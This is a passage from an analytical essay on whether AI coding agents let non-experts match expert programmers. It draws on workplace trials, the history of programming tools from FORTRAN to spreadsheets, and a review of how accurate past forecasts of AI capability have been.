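After the tasks, everyone answered five questions on coding, statistics and machine learning without ChatGPT. The group that had used ChatGPT for the tasks did no better than the group that hadn't. According to BCG, people who had done the coding task also scored no better on the coding question than people who hadn't. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. But three hours is a short time to learn data science, and nobody had told the participants they would be tested.

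Using ChatGPT also made people worse at judging it. Afterwards, participants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems, four of which it almost never got right. On all four, the group that had just used ChatGPT rated GPT-4's chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did. For example, they gave it about a 77% chance of drawing the word "hello" out of keyboard symbols, compared with 67% in the other group. Consultants who had been overconfident from the start gained only slightly less from the tool, so overconfidence did little damage on these tasks. It could do more damage where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody checks the work.

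The paper concludes that the work of non-technical staff using AI "is not interchangeable with that of data scientists", despite the similar scores on coding. Consultants using ChatGPT were still well behind data scientists on prediction, and they had not learned to work without it or become better at judging when to distrust it. The trial also did not include a whole project or advanced methods such as deep learning. Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams of less technical people should include someone who understands data science deeply to check their work.

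How much this conclusion still applies depends on the reason behind it. Failing to retain skills matters little to an accountant who will always have the tool, unless she needs those skills to check its work. A current agent could probably do the 2024 coding task without help, so repeating the trial would require harder tasks.

### Later comparisons of outsiders and insiders

Few researchers have since compared non-experts directly with professional programmers. The literature review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) used 144 sources for its question about audiences and tasks. Most of these sources describe vibe coding for novices, and about half describe it for experts. These categories refer to each source's intended audience, so the review reports no finding on how the two groups differ.

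Software developers, usually the insiders in such studies, were outsiders in an experiment at the British financial technology firm IG. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, had 78 employees plan and then write an article for the company's website, some with the firm's AI tools and some without. According to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the participants were 12 web analysts (the insiders, who write such articles regularly), 26 marketing specialists, and 40 data scientists and software developers.

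Some of the web analysts also had AI, so the experiment can compare outsiders with aided experts, which the BCG trial could not. Without AI, the web analysts planned much better articles than either group of outsiders. With AI, the three groups' plans were statistically indistinguishable. The marketing specialists' finished articles were also about as good as the web analysts', but the technologists' were consistently worse. With only 12 web analysts, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the technologists' shortfall is more informative than the apparent ties.

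In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) trace the technologists' problem to how they edited the AI's drafts. The technologists cut the drafts too short for search engines, removed lines asking the reader to act, and took out "marketing spin" whose purpose they didn't recognise. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. An accountant could damage a program written by a coding agent in the same way, for example by asking the agent to remove a login page she finds annoying.

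*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares novices using AI with experts in biology. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered difficult questions about laboratory work, alternating between using several AI models and using only the internet. On one test they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On another, the three scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. The novices' gains from AI were therefore 132% and 150% of the gaps between their unaided scores and the experts' scores. On a third test, the experts scored higher than the novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%.

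The novices led partly because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The models also often did better alone than with a novice. On the third test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices using AI. A share above 1 may therefore show little about non-experts.

A high score on written questions doesn't guarantee success at the work itself. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory, AI helped people start tasks and get further through them, but it did not raise the number who finished. This result may not apply well to software, because a coding agent can do most of the steps itself.

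### How the measure can mislead

An easy test, a risk the previous section mentioned, can make a tool appear to replace more expertise than it does. Suppose experts and aided non-experts pass all ten simple checks of the duplicate-payment program, while unaided non-experts pass 4. By the formula, the tool has closed 100% of the gap. If ten harder checks are added, with reversed payments and a second bank's file format, experts pass 9 of them, aided non-experts 3 and unaided non-experts none. The totals become 19, 13 and 4, and the share closed by the same tool drops to 60% (1 − 6/15), because the harder checks measure expertise that the simple ones missed.

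Balepur, Baumler and colleagues ran into this limit in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). They had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe, half with an agent and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets of code. Among the chatbot users, students with higher scores on a background quiz built better websites. Among the agent users, quiz scores had no detectable relationship with website quality, because nearly everyone's website scored highly. In both groups, quiz scores still predicted how well students could answer questions about their own code. The students averaged over five years of coding experience, so the study compares stronger and weaker programmers, not experts and non-experts.

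Researchers can also get a misleading result by leaving requirements such as security and maintenance out of the score. The BCG coding task was a one-off analysis that nobody had to protect from attackers or keep running. Session success rates, covered in the section on records of use, have a similar weakness. If the accountant's program is scored only on finding duplicates, it would get the same score even if strangers could read her clients' statements.

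Balepur and colleagues tested a small amount of maintenance. After the first task, every student had 20 minutes to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win, with only the limited chatbot for help. The former agent users did not do much better than the others, even though they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for that head start, the former agent users did worse, apparently because they understood their code less well. But most people who build software with an agent will also maintain it with one, so taking the agent away probably overstates how much they would struggle. A fairer test would let them keep the agent and ask them to make changes over a year, like the last of the four questions in the previous section.

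Average scores can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose that experts and non-experts using the tool each build 100 online shops. A sound shop scores 90 and a shop that leaks card numbers scores 0. If one of the experts' shops leaks, their average is 89.1. If five of the non-experts' shops leak, theirs is 85.5. If non-experts without the tool average 40, the tool has closed 93% of the gap between them and the experts (1 − 3.6/49.1), yet the non-experts' shops are still five times as likely to leak card numbers. Giving leaks a lower score would help, but people would disagree about how much lower, so it is better to report the number of serious failures separately.

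Short tasks cause a different problem, because whoever sets them has already done part of the expert's job. BCG's participants got instructions for handling missing, junk and duplicate data, and knew which question to answer. A client with two messy files might not know that the duplicates matter, or that the files could be used to answer a question.

The length of a task can also change the result. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025) followed 36 students from fields including music, finance and computer science through a graduate course in data analysis. In exercises of about 15 minutes, technically experienced students did significantly better than novices when they worked without AI, but not when they worked with it. The students then did four longer assignments, one every two weeks, all with AI available. Technical experience again predicted higher grades, with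 a one-unit rise in the experience score worth about six points. Familiarity with AI did not predict grades. Since nobody did the longer assignments without AI, we can't tell what share of the gap the tool closed, only that some of it remained. Experience may still have mattered because it affected how students used the AI. In the logs, the more experienced students wrote clearer prompts and asked the AI to improve their plans, while novices mostly asked it to fix immediate problems such as error messages.

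Deciding what to do may not always be the part of a task that still needs an expert. At IG, AI closed the gap more fully on planning the article than on writing it, but the researchers had already decided that the website needed an article. A plan for an assigned article is more like a specification than like the accountant's first insight that a program could check her clients' payments.

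## Earlier predictions that programmers would not be needed

Trials like BCG's measure what a tool can do at one moment, and the tool is often out of date by the time researchers publish. Forecasters can also look at what happened after people predicted that earlier tools would make programmers unnecessary. People have made such predictions repeatedly since the 1950s, although several of the best-known ones were more modest than their reputation.

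### From FORTRAN to low-code

In the early 1950s, anyone who wanted a computer to evaluate a formula had to break it into elementary machine instructions, a job known as coding. FORTRAN let people write something close to ordinary algebra instead, and a program called a compiler produced the instructions. IBM (1954) said in its preliminary report that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and would let many more people use its 704 computer. IBM estimated that coding and debugging made up more than half the cost of solving a typical problem. Less than a quarter went on "analysis and programming", roughly the work of deciding what to calculate and how. IBM did not expect FORTRAN to remove this work.

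IBM was therefore predicting the end of coders rather than programmers, and it was broadly right, since few people now write machine instructions by hand. It was wrong about debugging, which still takes a good part of programmers' time. A later IBM manual, *Fortran Automatic Coding System*, promised only "a substantial reduction in the training required to program" and in the time spent writing and debugging programs.

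COBOL, a business language that grew out of a meeting at the Pentagon in May 1959, used English words, so a line might read "ADD BONUS TO SALARY". Jean Sammet, one of its designers, recalled that they expected novices to write it and managers to read it (reproduced in XPUB's *Materials*). They never tested whether managers could. Shneiderman (1985), in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*, explains that English words were not enough because what a program means is at least as hard to grasp as how it is written. A manager could understand every word of a payroll program and still not notice that it taxed a bonus twice. COBOL made business computing much more common, and Shneiderman says the resulting demand for programmers benefited the whole industry.

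By 1981 there were too few programmers to meet that demand. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981) described companies that let other staff run their own queries, produce their own reports and build some complete applications. A month later, EDP Analyzer's *Supporting End User Programming* (1981) found employees outside the computing department who programmed as part of their daily work. The title of the consultant James Martin's book, *Application Development Without Programmers*, gave this trend a slogan. Its preface, which Willison quotes in *Application development without programmers* and dates to 1982, says that "nonprocedural" languages would change the whole of data processing. In such a language, the user describes the result and leaves the steps to the computer. In SQL, the best-known example, a user can request all payments above $500 without specifying how to search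 for them. Many analysts who know no other language now use SQL, but so do many professional programmers.

The Last One, a British product of 1981, got its name because it was supposed to be the last program anyone would need to write. In a magazine article also called *The Last One*, Tebbutt (1981) announced that ordinary people could now put their ideas on a computer without paying experts or learning to program. The user picked steps from menus, answered questions about the missing details, and got 100 to 200 lines of code in about six minutes. Tebbutt called these programs "absolutely bug free", but added that if one didn't work, the fault would be in the user's design. His claim therefore excluded design mistakes, such as flagging the monthly rent as a duplicate payment.

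He also conceded that the product was aimed at people who already designed systems for a living, and he expected it to create more computing jobs than it destroyed. The Last One was useful for routine business programs such as stock control, but it could not produce every kind of software and is now obsolete.

Tools for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) followed later in the 1980s. An analyst drew a system as a set of diagrams, and the tool generated some or all of the code. The computer scientist Fred Brooks was already sceptical of programming with diagrams, writing in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that nothing "even convincing, much less exciting" had come of it. CASE fell out of fashion in the 1990s, probably in part because drawing a complete and correct diagram took much the same skill as writing the program.

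Low-code tools let users assemble an application from ready-made forms and rules, an idea older than the term "low-code". Haacked's *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (2009) makes fun of a product that would supposedly let business analysts build applications ten times as fast with no programmers. Many businesses now use low-code tools for forms, approvals and simple databases, and call in programmers when the ready-made parts don't cover what they need.

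### More tools and more programmers

In most of these cases, one layer of skill became unnecessary, more people built simple software, and the number of professionals grew. The United States had an estimated 180,000 full-time programmers in 1973, based on the 1970 census and government wage surveys. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million software developers, more than nine times as many, while total employment had roughly doubled.

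The Bureau separately counts "computer programmers", who mainly turn other people's designs into code. There were about 120,000 in 2024, down from more than half a million around 2000. Offshoring and changing job titles explain part of the fall, but it also fits the pattern of one kind of job shrinking while the profession as a whole grows.

The growth in the number of programmers after FORTRAN and COBOL doesn't prove that better tools create programming jobs. Brooks points out that computers' performance for the price improved about a millionfold in 30 years, which made far more programs worth writing. Demand for programmers might therefore have grown nearly as fast with worse tools. Anyone who expects AI coding tools to increase the number of programmers needs a reason to think that people still want much more software than they have.

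Programmer employment is also a poor test of whether non-experts can match experts, because companies could hire more programmers for difficult systems while accountants learned to build good small programs on their own.

### Spreadsheets

The spreadsheet is the strongest case of non-experts building working software. A user types a formula into a cell and immediately sees the result, which updates whenever the numbers change. A sheet that calculates a loan repayment from an interest rate is a program, though many users would not call making one programming. The accountant could find simple duplicates in her clients' payments with a spreadsheet formula, without AI.

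Brooks expected no single new tool to make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, but he called spreadsheets and simple database systems "powerful tools" with many uses. By 1986, people routinely used them for jobs that had once required a custom COBOL program. Many of these users could not write a conventional program, yet Brooks found them adept at solving new problems. He thought the most effective way for many organisations to improve software productivity was to give such people computers with good general-purpose programs and "turn them loose".

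Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, collected audits that found errors in roughly nine out of ten spreadsheets in real use. Even a low error rate per formula can produce a figure this high. If a user gets each formula wrong 1% of the time, a sheet with 300 formulas has a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Panko also found that professional programmers make mistakes at a similar rate when they first write code, but they then spend much of their time testing, which most spreadsheet users don't do.

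Some of the errors are serious. In October 2020, England's public health agency left nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests out of its daily figures because an old spreadsheet format had run out of rows. The spreadsheet looked normal, so people relied on it for days.

Spreadsheets therefore let people build many kinds of small programs without an expert, though these programs were less reliable than an expert's. Most users accepted the lower reliability because their realistic alternative was a pocket calculator or no program at all, rather than a program written by a professional.

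### Brooks's two kinds of difficulty

Brooks argues that experts remained necessary through all of this because the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say." He divides the difficulty of software into essence, which comes from the problem, and accident, which comes from the tools. Deciding whether a reversed payment counts as a duplicate is part of the essence, because someone has to settle it in any programming language, while remembering where the commas go is accidental.

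Brooks uses simple arithmetic to show how much a better tool can help. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total effort, a tool that removes all of it multiplies productivity by 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). If the share is half, productivity doubles. A tenfold gain requires nine-tenths, and Brooks doubts that so much accidental work was left by 1986. He credits languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain, which implies that accidental work had taken up at least 80% of programmers' effort before then. Later tools had less accidental work to remove, so their gains were smaller.

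Brooks also argues that clients don't know what they want, and can't specify a modern program completely and correctly before they have tried some versions of it. He thinks the most important thing software builders do is work out the requirements with the client, one version at a time. No tool listed above did this well, although The Last One's questions were an attempt.

A weakness of Brooks's argument is that nobody has directly measured what share of programming work is essential. A defender can classify whatever a new tool automates as accidental and whatever remains as essential, which makes the argument impossible to disprove. To avoid this, a forecaster has to list the essential tasks in advance. Brooks names three: the specification, design and testing of what he calls the conceptual construct.

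### Which expertise becomes scarce

Brooks's argument concerns how hard the work is. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that when a machine takes over some of workers' tasks, the effect on the workers depends on whether it takes the easy tasks or the hard ones.

One study compares two kinds of American clerk between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that needed specialised knowledge. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, so employment fell from 1.62 to 1.11 million while real wages rose by 39%. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as working out prices, and left counting and stocking shelves, which almost anyone could do. Employment rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and wages fell by 13%.

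Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise in a task by how rare and specialised the words in its official description are. When a job came to require more expertise, wages tended to rise and employment to fall, and when it came to require less, the reverse tended to happen. They acknowledge that rising productivity could also explain what happened to the accounting clerks, because employers would have needed fewer of them.

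In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI coding tools will affect senior and junior software engineers differently. Writing routine code is one of a senior engineer's easier tasks, so a tool that does it leaves more time for design and should raise the engineer's pay. Writing such code is a junior engineer's main skill, so they predict lower wages for beginners. They add that the number of jobs may grow as people enter the field who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

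Their prediction for senior engineers assumes tools like GitHub's Copilot, which handle standard code and routine debugging. Current coding agents also make design decisions. If they take over enough of these, the same theory predicts that what happened to the inventory clerks will happen to senior engineers.

The theory also ranks expertise on a single scale, so anyone who can do a hard task can do all the easier ones. That fits junior and senior engineers fairly well but not the accountant, who knows more than an engineer about payments and less about security. And the theory assumes that people still do whatever the machine can't. If an agent could do every part of the job, the theory would have no tasks left to describe. Autor and Thompson treat that possibility as a separate scenario.

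### Counting a base rate

A forecaster has to decide what counts as the prediction coming true before turning these cases into a base rate. The table scores seven tools by three standards. Some scores are debatable, especially those in the middle column.

| Tool | Made some skill unnecessary | Let non-experts build some kind of software alone | Removed the general need for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
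| FORTRAN | Yes | Arguably, scientists' own calculations | No |
| COBOL | Yes | No | No |
| Query and report languages | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Last One | Yes, for routine business programs | No, mostly analysts | No |
| CASE | Doubtful | No | No |
| Spreadsheets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low-code | Yes | Yes, for forms and simple databases | No |

Of the seven earlier cases, six made some skill unnecessary, three or four let non-experts build some kind of software alone, and none removed the general need for experts. An optimist could therefore accurately cite a base rate of 86% and a sceptic one of 0%, because they would be counting different outcomes.

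None of the seven tools removed the need for experts, but the next one still could. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a chance of 1 in 9, or 11%. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. If each tool had independently had a 35% chance of removing the need for experts, all seven would still have failed about 5% of the time. The cases aren't fully independent either. Query languages, The Last One and CASE were all responses to the same shortage of programmers, so there were effectively fewer than seven separate trials.

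How a forecaster collects cases also matters. A search for famous predictions that programmers would disappear turns up Martin's title and The Last One's name, but could easily miss spreadsheets, which became popular without any such slogan. People are also more likely to remember predictions that now look foolish. A list of tools gives a fairer count than a list of slogans, although it still leaves out tools that have been forgotten.

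The forecaster should also match the standard to the question. The first of the four questions in the section on resolution criteria is about a personal tool that finds duplicate payments. The middle column applies to it, and the history there is fairly encouraging. Spreadsheets show that non-experts can build such tools, though not that their tools work as well as an expert's. The fourth question, about a business system that someone has to maintain for a year, is closer to the right-hand column, where the history is discouraging.

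### Does the history apply to coding agents?

The main objection to using this base rate is that every earlier tool left the design to a person. A FORTRAN compiler translated whatever formula it received, even a wrong one, and a spreadsheet will add up the wrong column if the user selects it. A coding agent makes design choices itself, such as how to store the accountant's statements, and corrects many of its own errors. In a 1959 conference talk reproduced in HOPL's *COBOL*, the computer scientist Charles Katz said the time had "not yet come" when people could just state a problem and expect the computer to choose a method and deliver the results. People can now do this for many programs.

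Brooks's essay also contains a premise that no longer holds. He accepted that a computer could go straight from a problem to a program in a few areas, such as sorting, where a handful of numbers describe the problem and experts have written down rules for choosing a method. He found it hard even to imagine this extending to ordinary software, but coding agents now routinely write such software from a description of the problem.

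Autor and Thompson explain how this became possible. Earlier programs could only follow rules that somebody had spelled out, and people know many things that they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. AI models learn from examples instead. In 1986, Brooks saw value in programs that would pass the best programmers' knowledge on to inexperienced ones, but he expected it to be hard to find experts who could explain why they did what they did. AI models remove this obstacle because they can learn from the experts' code without an explanation.

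A sceptic could reply that earlier tools also seemed different in kind from what came before. IBM wrote in 1954 that "for the first time" an automatic system could produce programs that ran about as fast as hand-written ones. Tebbutt (1981), in *Development of The Last One*, wrote that the system "really does write genuine programs", unlike those that joined ready-made pieces together. The Last One also had rough versions of features that now seem new. It checked the user's design for gaps, asked about them, wrote two versions of each program, tested both and kept the better one. Brooks noted that people had been anticipating automatic programming for almost 40 years, and cited the computer scientist David Parnas's view that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. The sceptic could then say that English, used in prompts,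 is the next such language.

This reply shows that a feeling of novelty is weak evidence, because people had it each time, but it doesn't show that the tools were all alike. IBM was largely right to call FORTRAN a first, yet experts were still needed because FORTRAN did not take over the work that required them. The useful comparison is therefore between what a tool does and the tasks that kept experts employed, which Brooks lists as specification, design and testing. FORTRAN did none of these, and The Last One did a little specification and testing for short business programs. Coding agents do a good deal of all three, which is the most important difference between them and the earlier tools.

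They differ less in finding out what the client wants. The accountant may not know that she cares about reversed payments until she sees one flagged. An agent can help by producing a new version within minutes, which allows the trial and revision that Brooks recommended. This works for faults she can see, but not for hidden ones, such as a web page that exposes her clients' statements. Unless the agent points out such problems, she can miss them, as the spreadsheet users missed their errors.

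Forecasters can weight the reference class by how likely they think it is to apply. Suppose a forecaster gives non-experts an 11% chance of matching experts on the maintained business system if the history applies, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If she is 90% sure that it applies, her forecast is 16% (0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 60%). If she is 50% sure, it is 36%. Recounting the seven cases more carefully would change her forecast much less than changing her mind about whether coding agents belong with them.

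## How accurate forecasts of AI capability have been

The history of programming tools gives a forecaster only seven cases, but people have checked well over a hundred forecasts about AI against what happened. Although hardly any of these forecasts concern non-experts, they show how large forecasters' errors tend to be, and in which direction.

### A gold medal at the mathematics olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants included experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers asked them 172 questions, of which 38 had definite answers by mid-2025.

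Four of those 38 questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests, and superforecasters and domain experts both guessed too low on all four, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

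The Brier score measures how bad such a miss is. It is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95, or (0.023 − 1)², and the experts scored 0.84, or (0.086 − 1)². A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

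Forecasting 50% for everything is still a poor method. If a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 20 events and one of them happens, her average Brier score is about 0.05, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 (lower is better). One low forecast that goes wrong may just be bad luck, so it matters whether the same forecasters missed repeatedly.

The other three tests covered mathematics problems, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters gave the results that AI achieved probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' estimates would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all of them happening. But progress in language models was behind all four, so the superforecasters may have made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

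Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

### Panels that answer set questions

Forecasters in an earlier tournament had made similar underestimates. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to compare models, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias. Prieto doubts that the overestimates reveal much about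 AI, partly because most of the supercomputers covered by the questions run scientific simulations.

The AI Digest survey, taken around the end of 2024, had 11 questions about 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, found the median forecasts for benchmarks fairly accurate. They were almost exact for hard mathematics (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for machine-learning research problems. They were too low for everyday computer tasks (60% against 72.6%) and hacking contests (62% against 82%), and too high for fixing faults in real software (88% against 80.9%). Some respondents had an advantage on the mathematics question, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the top score from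 2% to 24% by the time they answered.

The respondents did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four categories. OpenAI dropped one category and raised its ratings in the other three, to which the median forecasts had given probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30%. Those three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time, although three questions is a very small sample.

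The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since mid-2025. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was 5 of 15 problems and that the previous best models had together solved 3, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

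LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered longer software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in a given share of attempts. When the survey opened, the best model's horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

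The same experts gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. In November, METR estimated that its horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If the 80% horizon has grown that fast since May, it passed eight hours in about October 2026. LEAP's next two waves covered the risks and then the benefits of AI, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

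AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveys thousands of AI researchers, mostly about dates too distant to score. Its 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. That was 13 years earlier than the previous year's median, and such a large shift makes the median a poor guide to the date. The survey also gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. This task resembles the online shop in the third of the four questions above, but the forecast was for AI working alone, not for a non-expert directing it. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

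### Forecasters who grade themselves

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, its team counts 33 (48%) as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Giving half credit for the partly right ones raises the hit rate to 57%. The latest batch did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

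In an analysis of the earlier editions that gave half credit for partial hits, predictions about AI companies and products scored 75%, those about research scored 63%, and those about investment and geopolitics scored 38% each. Many of the misses were wrong only about timing. For example, the team predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer than that.

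*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over first programming and then AI research by 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places one year after publication would take about 18 months.

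The 65% depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. The result for the length of coding tasks depends even more on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario, but 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Their preliminary update in July put the overall pace at about 75%.

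Later, in November, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario predicted that AI would speed up AI software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, which is a similar but not identical measure.

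Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, made ten forecasts in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five about an 80% chance and five about 20%. The table shows her mid-August judgments from *Hurtling through 2026*.

| Field | 80% forecast | 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at a new card game: not yet |
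| Logistics | Organise a child's party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry: not yet |
| Game design | Make a game as good as the worst that sell: probably done | Make a long game as good as an acclaimed one: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: met in spirit |

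Cotra hesitated over the last one because people doubted that AI could explain its proofs well enough to publish. AI-written papers on famous open problems have since made that doubt hard to sustain. If nothing else in the table changes by 31 December, and the probable success in game design counts, her average Brier score will be 0.22. If the party and the short film also come true, it will be 0.10. A forecaster who gave only probabilities of 80% and 20%, and whose predictions came true at those rates, would average 0.16 in the long run. Two debatable verdicts could therefore determine whether she scores better or worse than that forecaster.

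In January 2026, Cotra expected AI's time horizon for 50% success on software tasks to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 to 40 hours as a likely range. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was too low, and she guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the year would end above 100 hours.

Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (roughly 40 hours). It is hard to tell how far that exceeds Cotra's 24 hours, because METR has changed its set of tasks and the human completion times may be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible error in those times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 40 hours into anything from 17 to 92. The doubling time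 is much more reliable, because it changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Public claims

People who make claims on podcasts and social media have a much worse record. The LessWrong review *2025 in AI predictions* grades a convenience sample of 12 predictions about that year. One was right, one was partly right and ten were wrong, nine of which overestimated AI progress. The wrong predictions included Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and an X account's claim that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The one correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, who said that no AI system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025.

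The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five, and one had come true, the olympiad gold medal that the 2022 panel had thought unlikely. Two of the four misses, Musk's claim and Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, are also in the LessWrong review, so the ledger adds less evidence than it seems to.

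### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Panels' benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low or about right, while public claims about the near future have mostly been too high. The table shows some exceptions, which help test the possible explanations.

| Forecasters | Benchmarks and tests | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Too low | Climate technology too high |
| Metaculus tournament | Too low | Computing power and research papers too high |
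| AI Digest survey | About right or too low, except software faults | AI revenue far too low, public concern too high |
| LEAP | Too low | Too early to score |
| *AI 2027* | Software faults too high | AI revenue slightly too low, OpenAI's valuation too high |
| Public claims about 2025 | Mostly too high | Mostly too high |

One explanation for public forecasts being too high is that someone who expects an uneventful year has little reason to post about it. Suppose 1,000 people make forecasts that scatter evenly around the truth, and only the 50 who expect the most publish theirs. All 50 public forecasts will be too high, even though the 1,000 forecasts are unbiased on average. The LessWrong review acknowledges this selection effect. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic about their products.

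If the choice to speak publicly skews forecasts upward, public claims should be too high even when they concern benchmarks. The LessWrong review has one clear example, a prediction that AI would score 75% on a very hard exam by the end of 2025. The best score listed in the review was 37.2%. The AI Digest panel's forecast for a hard mathematics benchmark on the same date was off by less than a point. These results fit the explanation, but the evidence that public claims are too high comes from a single post.

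Comparing panels with public speakers is also unfair to the speakers, because a panel's median hides its most extreme forecasts. A few AI Digest respondents predicted scores above the theoretical maximum on one benchmark, and taking the median removed their influence. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. Some of the difference between panels and public claims therefore comes from comparing a group with one person.

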